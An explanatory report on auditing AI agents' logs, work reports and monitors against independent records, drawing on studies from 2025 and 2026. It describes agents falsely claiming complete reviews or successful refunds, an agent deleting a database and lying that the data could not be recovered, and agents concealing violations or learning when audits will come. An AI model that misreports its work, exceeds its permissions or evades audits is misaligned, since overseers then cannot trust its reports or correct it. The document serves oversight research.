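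Each outside event should match only one log entry. When Dai and colleagues asked an AI model to get false entries past their checks, the checks caught all 65 attempts that used newly written text but missed all 35 that repeated a genuine sentence, because they tested only whether the sentence had ever occurred. Such a test would also have passed all four of Horizon's entries for the cash delivery at Dalmellington. A one-line change that let each event match only once would have caught every repeat in the second round of 50 attempts.

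The results need two figures for the log, two for the summary and two for the monitor.

| | Completeness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Log | Share of outside events that appear in the log | Share of log entries that describe real events correctly |
| Summary | Share of the facts the user needed that the summary includes | Share of its claims that are true |
| Monitor | Share of bad actions that set off an alert | Share of alerts that concern a real bad action |

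A combined score would hide important differences. An empty log, for example, has no false entries, but it omits everything the agent did. To test the summary, the tester has to decide in advance which facts the user needs, since a good summary leaves out most of what the agent did.

A false summary may also be an honest mistake. *DecepEval* (2026), a test of deception by agents, gives its judge the original and final code, the commands the agent ran, the test results the agent saw and the results of hidden tests. It tells the judge not to guess at the agent's intent. A judge can use this evidence to distinguish an agent that reported a failed test as passed from one whose code passed every visible test but failed a hidden one.

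### Estimating what the log missed

The figures in this example are invented. An agent's log contains 940 actions. A receiving service recorded 200 actions by the same agent, and 188 of them match entries in the log.

- Completeness: 188 ÷ 200 = 94 per cent
- Estimated total: 940 ÷ 0.94 = 1,000 actions

Ecologists estimate fish populations in much the same way, by marking some fish, releasing them and seeing what share of a later catch is marked. With only 200 outside events, the 95 per cent range for completeness is roughly 90 to 97 per cent, so the total could be from about 970 to 1,050.

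The estimate assumes that the log's entries are real. Suppose 192 of them describe requests to this service, but the service recorded only 188. If the other four never happened, 98 per cent of the log's entries for this service are real. If the same share of the whole log is real, it has only about 920 real entries, and the estimated total falls to about 980.

A bigger problem arises if both records tend to miss the same events. Suppose the agent took another 100 actions through a stolen account that neither record covered. The true total would be 1,100 actions, and the log would contain about 85 per cent of them, but the tester would still find 188 matches out of 200, or 94 per cent. More checks against the same service would not reveal the error.

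*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) states this limit precisely. If two histories would leave identical records, no rule based only on those records can tell them apart. In one example, an agent's log lists three emails, but an independent mail gateway recorded four. The gateway's record refutes the claim that the agent sent only three. From the log alone, an auditor could not tell whether the agent had sent three emails or had sent four and logged three.

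A log can be missing actions even if a test finds no omissions. In another invented example, a tester checks 100 randomly chosen actions and finds all of them in the log. If the log were missing 3 per cent of actions, a sample of 100 would still show no omissions about 5 per cent of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.048). The tester can therefore be 95 per cent confident only that the log is missing no more than about 3 per cent of actions. When a test finds no omissions, this limit is about 3 divided by the number of checks, so lowering it to 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000 checks with no omissions.

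A random sample is also likely to contain few of the actions that matter most. If an agent leaves only its forbidden actions out of its log, and these make up one in 10,000 of its actions, a sample of 3,000 will probably contain none. The tester should therefore sample separately from risky categories, such as payments, deletions and connections to unfamiliar addresses.

### What each outside record can show

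| Outside record | Can show | Cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Final state of files | Whether the promised change is there | Changes the agent made and then reversed |
| Tests run again | Whether the code passes now | Whether the agent ran the tests, or faults they don't cover |
| Receiving service's records | Which requests arrived and what they did | Actions that never reached that service |
| Network records | When data moved, how much, and the next address it went to | The content of encrypted traffic, or work inside one machine |
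| Power meters | Roughly how much computing took place | What the computing was for |
| People affected | Damage that no log covers | The cause, or damage they haven't noticed |

Rerunning tests can confirm a claim that the agent had no basis for making. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a test in which coding agents build and modify other agents, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program produced the required output in both trial cases, but it had never run that version of the file. The program might still have worked, but none of the agent's runs had shown that. To catch such a claim, a tester has to run the final file and also compare it with the versions in the transcript. The tester also needs a separate copy of the tests, in case the agent has changed them.

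A quick look at the final state can mislead too. *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) describes an agent made by the software company Replit that deleted 1,206 records of executives from a user's database and added 4,000 fake users. Someone who only counted records would have found more than before. The agent also falsely told the user that the data could not be recovered. The user was a useful witness because he knew what the database should contain, but only an attempt at recovery could test the agent's claim.

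### Network traffic and electricity

Network records can reveal that an agent is doing something unexpected even when nobody can read the traffic. During an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, monitoring picked up unusual data leaving the test system through Tor, an anonymity network. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer About Every AI*, staff contained the incident within an hour.

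Electricity use is a cruder check. In a last invented example, a company's log lists 1,000 processors as idle all day, drawing 100 watts each. They should use 2.4 megawatt-hours (MWh) in 24 hours, but the meter shows 12 MWh, an average of 500 watts per processor. If the meter covers only the processors, the log is wrong. If it also covers cooling and other equipment, the tester needs to know how much that equipment normally uses, but even doubling the expected total would give only 4.8 MWh. The reading doesn't show what the processors were doing, which could have been training a model, serving customers or repeating a faulty calculation.

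A reading of 2.4 MWh would be weaker evidence that the log was right. If a busy processor draws 700 watts, eight of them working all day would add only about 5 per cent to the total, an increase that a poor meter might not register. An agent running on another company's computers would use almost no electricity on site.

Meters are therefore better suited to checking a data centre than an agent. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Baker and colleagues, considers how countries could check each other's declarations about large-scale AI computing. In one proposal, devices that both sides have inspected intercept the data passing between chips and look for discrepancies with the declared use. Another uses secured chips to check that declared work is accurate, for example by reproducing it, and power meters to estimate whether that work accounts for all the computing. Reproducing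 a job can show that what was declared is true, while the meter can reveal a large job missing from the declaration.

Baker and colleagues think both methods could work with existing AI chips, although the strongest network devices would need newly designed hardware beside the chips. They also suggest tamper-proof enclosures and security cameras to keep track of the chips, because an operator could move them to a building without a meter. These proposals don't establish how small a hidden job inspectors could detect in practice.

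### How newer models describe their work

Newer models still claim work they haven't done. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models five long but feasible reviewing jobs, such as a security audit and a check of a collection of mathematical proofs. They asked each agent to explain how it had scoped its review, then compared its final report with its transcript. A file counted as read if the agent had received at least one line found only in that file.

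Even by this generous standard, the agents failed to read every file in 68 per cent of 1,140 runs. In 80 per cent of those incomplete runs, the final report was misleading because the agent either falsely claimed a full review or did not mention the unread files. The results for six of the models show how much their reporting differed.

| Model | Runs in which it read every file | Incomplete runs: claimed a full review | Incomplete runs: didn't mention the gap | Incomplete runs: admitted the gap |
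|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 59% | 0% | 41% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25% | 64% | 19% | 17% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 58% | 37% | 5% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 10% | 66% | 24% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40% | 52% | 13% | 35% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 55% | 30% | 15% |

Gemini's figures cover only 40 runs, because it refused the three jobs that involved code. The other models each had 100.

The false claims hid missed defects. Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58 per cent of them, while agents that had read something from every file missed 32 per cent. Agents that admitted a gap missed 77 per cent, but their users knew that the review was incomplete. In a separate experiment with six models, more runs covered every file when agents had to share the work with helper agents. When coverage was still incomplete, however, 83 to 100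 per cent of reports were misleading, depending on the model.

Smyth and colleagues note that OpenAI blamed o3's false claims on training that rewarded attempts for looking successful. OpenAI said it reduced the problem by giving models impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. The three GPT-5.6 models, released after that change, still gave misleading reports in 94 per cent of their incomplete runs. This test differed from Transluce's, so the figures can't show whether OpenAI's models have become more or less honest since o3.

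The percentages also depend on the choice of jobs. Smyth and colleagues built large collections of files partly because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour, and they developed the jobs mainly by testing Claude Opus. They also treated the transcripts as the record of what happened. If the software failed to log a file that an agent had read, the agent's true claim to have read it could count as false.

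Checking against a database avoids that dependence on the transcript. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, analysed 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations in which eight families of models handled airline, shop and telephone requests. A program checked whether each conversation left the database in the right state. Of the 1,730 failures, 616 ended with the agent claiming to have completed the request, for example by telling a customer that it had issued a refund. That is 36 per cent of the failures and 6 per cent of all conversations. If every successful conversation ended with a similar claim, about 7 per cent of such claims were false.

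Agents made false claims in 45 per cent of failures for airline requests and 47 per cent for shops, but only 3 per cent for telephone support, where the simulated customer could check the result. Agents may make fewer false claims when somebody else can see the state of the system. But telephone support was the only kind of task with this feature, so something else about it could explain the difference.

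Advani also found false claims in 76 per cent of 1,879 failed tasks involving personal apps such as email and calendars. This figure is a poor guide to current agents because it comes from older models, including GPT-4o, and excludes runs in which the agent never declared success or failure.

In one part of its test, the more recent *AgentSWE* compared what the finished agents claimed with logs of their effects, the final state and the files they produced. At least one claim contradicted the evidence in 13 of 33 runs. In the other parts, all nine unsupported reports by the coding agents claimed completion, while none of the 21 reports that admitted failure or partial completion was contradicted. This suggests that an agent's admission deserves more trust than its claim of success, although finding no errors in 21 reports is still consistent with an error rate of about 13 per cent.

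Robot control has the same problem. *From Language to Action* (2026) compared models' assessments of their own success in simulated tasks with the state of the simulated world, and found that models sometimes counted failures as successes. A real robot has no simulator state to check against, so the tester would need a camera or a human observer.

Cases from real use add to the variety of known false reports, but they don't give a reliable rate. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) starts from cases in which a user challenged a report and the agent admitted that it was wrong or unsupported. One agent had claimed to fix the setup of a database, but its code discarded every instruction meant for the database. This method misses false reports that nobody challenged, and it may include true ones that the agent retracted under pressure. Smyth and colleagues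 cite a study of 20,574 coding sessions in which inaccurate self-reports made up about 23 per cent of the misaligned behaviour found. That figure doesn't measure how many sessions or reports contained a false claim.

### Checking the log from both sides

Dai and colleagues tested logs against an outside ledger that recorded every message between the harness and the model, every program started and every file changed. They classed events missing from the log as omissions, and log entries with no match in the ledger as false or altered.

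The ledger exposed a fault in SWE-agent, a widely used harness, that the researchers had not planted. SWE-agent accepts only one tool call at a time. When a model sent several together, the harness rejected them and logged neither the model's message nor the rejection. The resulting logs looked complete, but calls were missing in 19 of 28 runs. Across five harnesses, the researchers judged that 33 of 365 unaltered logs would have misled a reader, and nearly all of these came from SWE-agent.

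They then altered logs on purpose and compared each with its ledger. In the cleanest test, they fixed every matching rule before the runs began. The comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and found no false additions in 84 unaltered logs. In an earlier test, it caught 109 of 115 alterations, but 37 of the 115 unaltered logs set off false alarms under the exemptions they had named beforehand. Only one did after they read the logs and added more exemptions, which makes the lower figure less convincing.

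A ledger can share a source of error with the log. In 14 runs, a modified harness was set to change a failed test result into a pass before sending it to the model. The false result then appeared in both the log and the ledger's copy of the messages. But the ledger had also recorded the exit code, a number a program returns when it finishes to indicate success or failure. In all 11 runs that had a failed result to change, the exit code showed that the reported pass was false.

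The ledger's operator could also falsify it. To check for this, Dai and colleagues retrieved the AI provider's copies of all 708 calls to the model in one set of runs, and every copy matched the ledger. An auditor who doubts both the harness and the ledger's operator would need such copies, which not every provider keeps.

### How well monitors detect false records

A developer may state how much activity its monitor covers without stating how much wrongdoing it catches. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) reports that OpenAI monitors about 99.9 per cent of its internal coding traffic and that the review arrives about 30 minutes later. At Anthropic, people read roughly 30 summaries a week after automated systems have filtered the activity. To measure how much such monitors catch, a tester could plant known bad actions among ordinary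 ones and count how many set off alerts. The tester should also check a random sample of activity that set off no alert. The delay before review matters too, because an agent can do a lot of damage in half an hour.

Dai and colleagues gave AI models and people altered and unaltered logs, without the ledger, and measured their detection and false-alarm rates. The likelihood ratio in the table is the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate.

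| Reader | Altered logs flagged | Unaltered logs flagged | Likelihood ratio of a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% | About 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% | About 2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% | About 2.5 |
| Majority of three people | 37% | 10% | About 4 |

Gemini caught the most alterations, but it also flagged so many unaltered logs that its alerts are the weakest evidence that a log was altered. Claude's alerts are much stronger evidence, though it missed half the alterations. If only 1 log in 100 had been altered, even Claude's alerts would be wrong about nine times in ten.

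The AI readers also overestimated how well they had supported their answers. The share of citations they claimed were corroborated was 18 to 55 percentage points higher than the share a mechanical check found. Giving them the ledger as well barely changed the share of corroborated citations. The program that compared the two records line by line did much better than an AI reader given the ledger as extra material.

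Advani found a similar weakness in AI judges that read customer-service conversations and decided whether the agent had done the job. He scored them by how often they rated a false success as more suspicious than a true one; guessing would score 50 per cent. None of the five judge models exceeded 65 per cent, even when given the full task specification. They tended to accept confident closing messages, which were common in false successes.

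A simple program trained on word frequencies scored 83 per cent. With the same number of alerts, such programs found four to eight times as many false successes as the best judge. But they were trained on cases with known outcomes from the same kind of work, so a company would need checked examples of its own. Several of the judges, including GPT-4o and o3-mini, were old by 2026, and newer ones might do better.

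Human reviewers can be swayed in the same way. In an analysis described by Help Net Security, researchers at the University of Oxford and SaferAI warn that an agent usually sends an explanation along with its code, and that reviewers tend to accept the intent it states. A reviewer could guard against this by looking at the changes and the outside records before reading the explanation.

### When agents try to hide violations

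An agent may behave differently if it expects a check. The economists Joshua Gans and Richard Holden model this in an October 2026 working paper, *When does randomized oversight align AI agents that can conceal?* In their model, according to Market Business News' *AI agent audits depend on records the agent cannot erase*, a provider sets an agent's objective and decides when to inspect its work. The agent can stay within its authority or break the rules, and if it breaks them, it can spend effort hiding the evidence.

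In the model, occasional random audits can deter every type of agent, provided that:

- some evidence of a violation survives the agent's attempts to hide it
- the agent can't find out before acting whether an audit will follow
- the provider can build a large enough penalty into the agent's objective.

A simplified calculation shows why it matters that evidence survives. Suppose a violation is worth 1 point to the agent, the provider audits 1 run in 100, and an audit finds hidden evidence half the time. The agent would be caught in 1 violation out of 200, so it would expect to lose by breaking the rules only if the penalty were more than 200 points. If the agent can easily erase all the evidence, its chance of being caught is zero and no penalty is large enough to deter it.

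More frequent audits stop some agents from breaking the rules, but give the others a stronger reason to hide what they did. So a provider that audits more and finds fewer violations can't tell from this alone whether agents are behaving better or hiding more. Independent records would help distinguish the two. Gans and Holden also find that an agent facing an impossible task may prefer an unauthorised attempt if it earns credit only for finishing, and that giving credit for stopping safely reduces this incentive.

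This result is theoretical, and real agents may not weigh rewards and penalties as the model assumes. Keeping an audit secret may also be difficult. *Blindfold* (2026) found that on the systems it examined, the agent could learn whether an audit was coming without extra effort. An agent told what to look for could defeat the audit. Deciding at random whether to audit each action, instead of deciding once for a whole run, made the audit valid again.

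### Cost, privacy and realistic tests

Checking everything by hand is rarely practical. Help Net Security calculates that a person reading one action a minute would need 12 days nonstop to read the roughly 17,600 actions of the Hugging Face intrusion. At the same speed, 3,000 random checks would take 50 hours, which is feasible for a large developer but not for every test. Automatic matching takes far fewer resources. In one set of runs, the ledger that Dai and colleagues used needed to be only slightly larger than the logs it checked, although their own version took up 2.8 times as much space because it stored some files repeatedly.

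An outside record can also become a second store of customers' messages, passwords or medical details. Halo-record, an open-source logging tool, reduces this risk by storing hashes and a redacted summary instead of the original values. An investigator who has a copy of an email can check whether it matches the stored hash, but can't recover the text of an email from the hash alone. Hashing only weakly protects short values such as phone numbers, because someone can hash every possible number and look for a match. The tool removes secrets that match common patterns, so it may miss unusual ones.

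Agents may also behave differently in tests than in normal work. Smyth and colleagues tried to limit this by using neutral instructions and the companies' own software. If models are more careful when they suspect a test, real reports could be worse than the results suggest. But real jobs are often shorter or easier than the ones in Smyth and colleagues' test, which could make false claims less common. The runs Dai and colleagues used lasted at most seven minutes. Some agents work for hours and have more opportunities to lose or alter records, so these problems could be more common in real use than in those runs.

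A company can reduce this uncertainty by checking a random sample of its agents' everyday work against the records of the services that received the agents' requests, without telling the agents which jobs it will check. It should repeat the test whenever it changes the model. Help Net Security notes that a monitor keeps comparing a new model with what was normal for the old one until somebody updates the monitor's rules.
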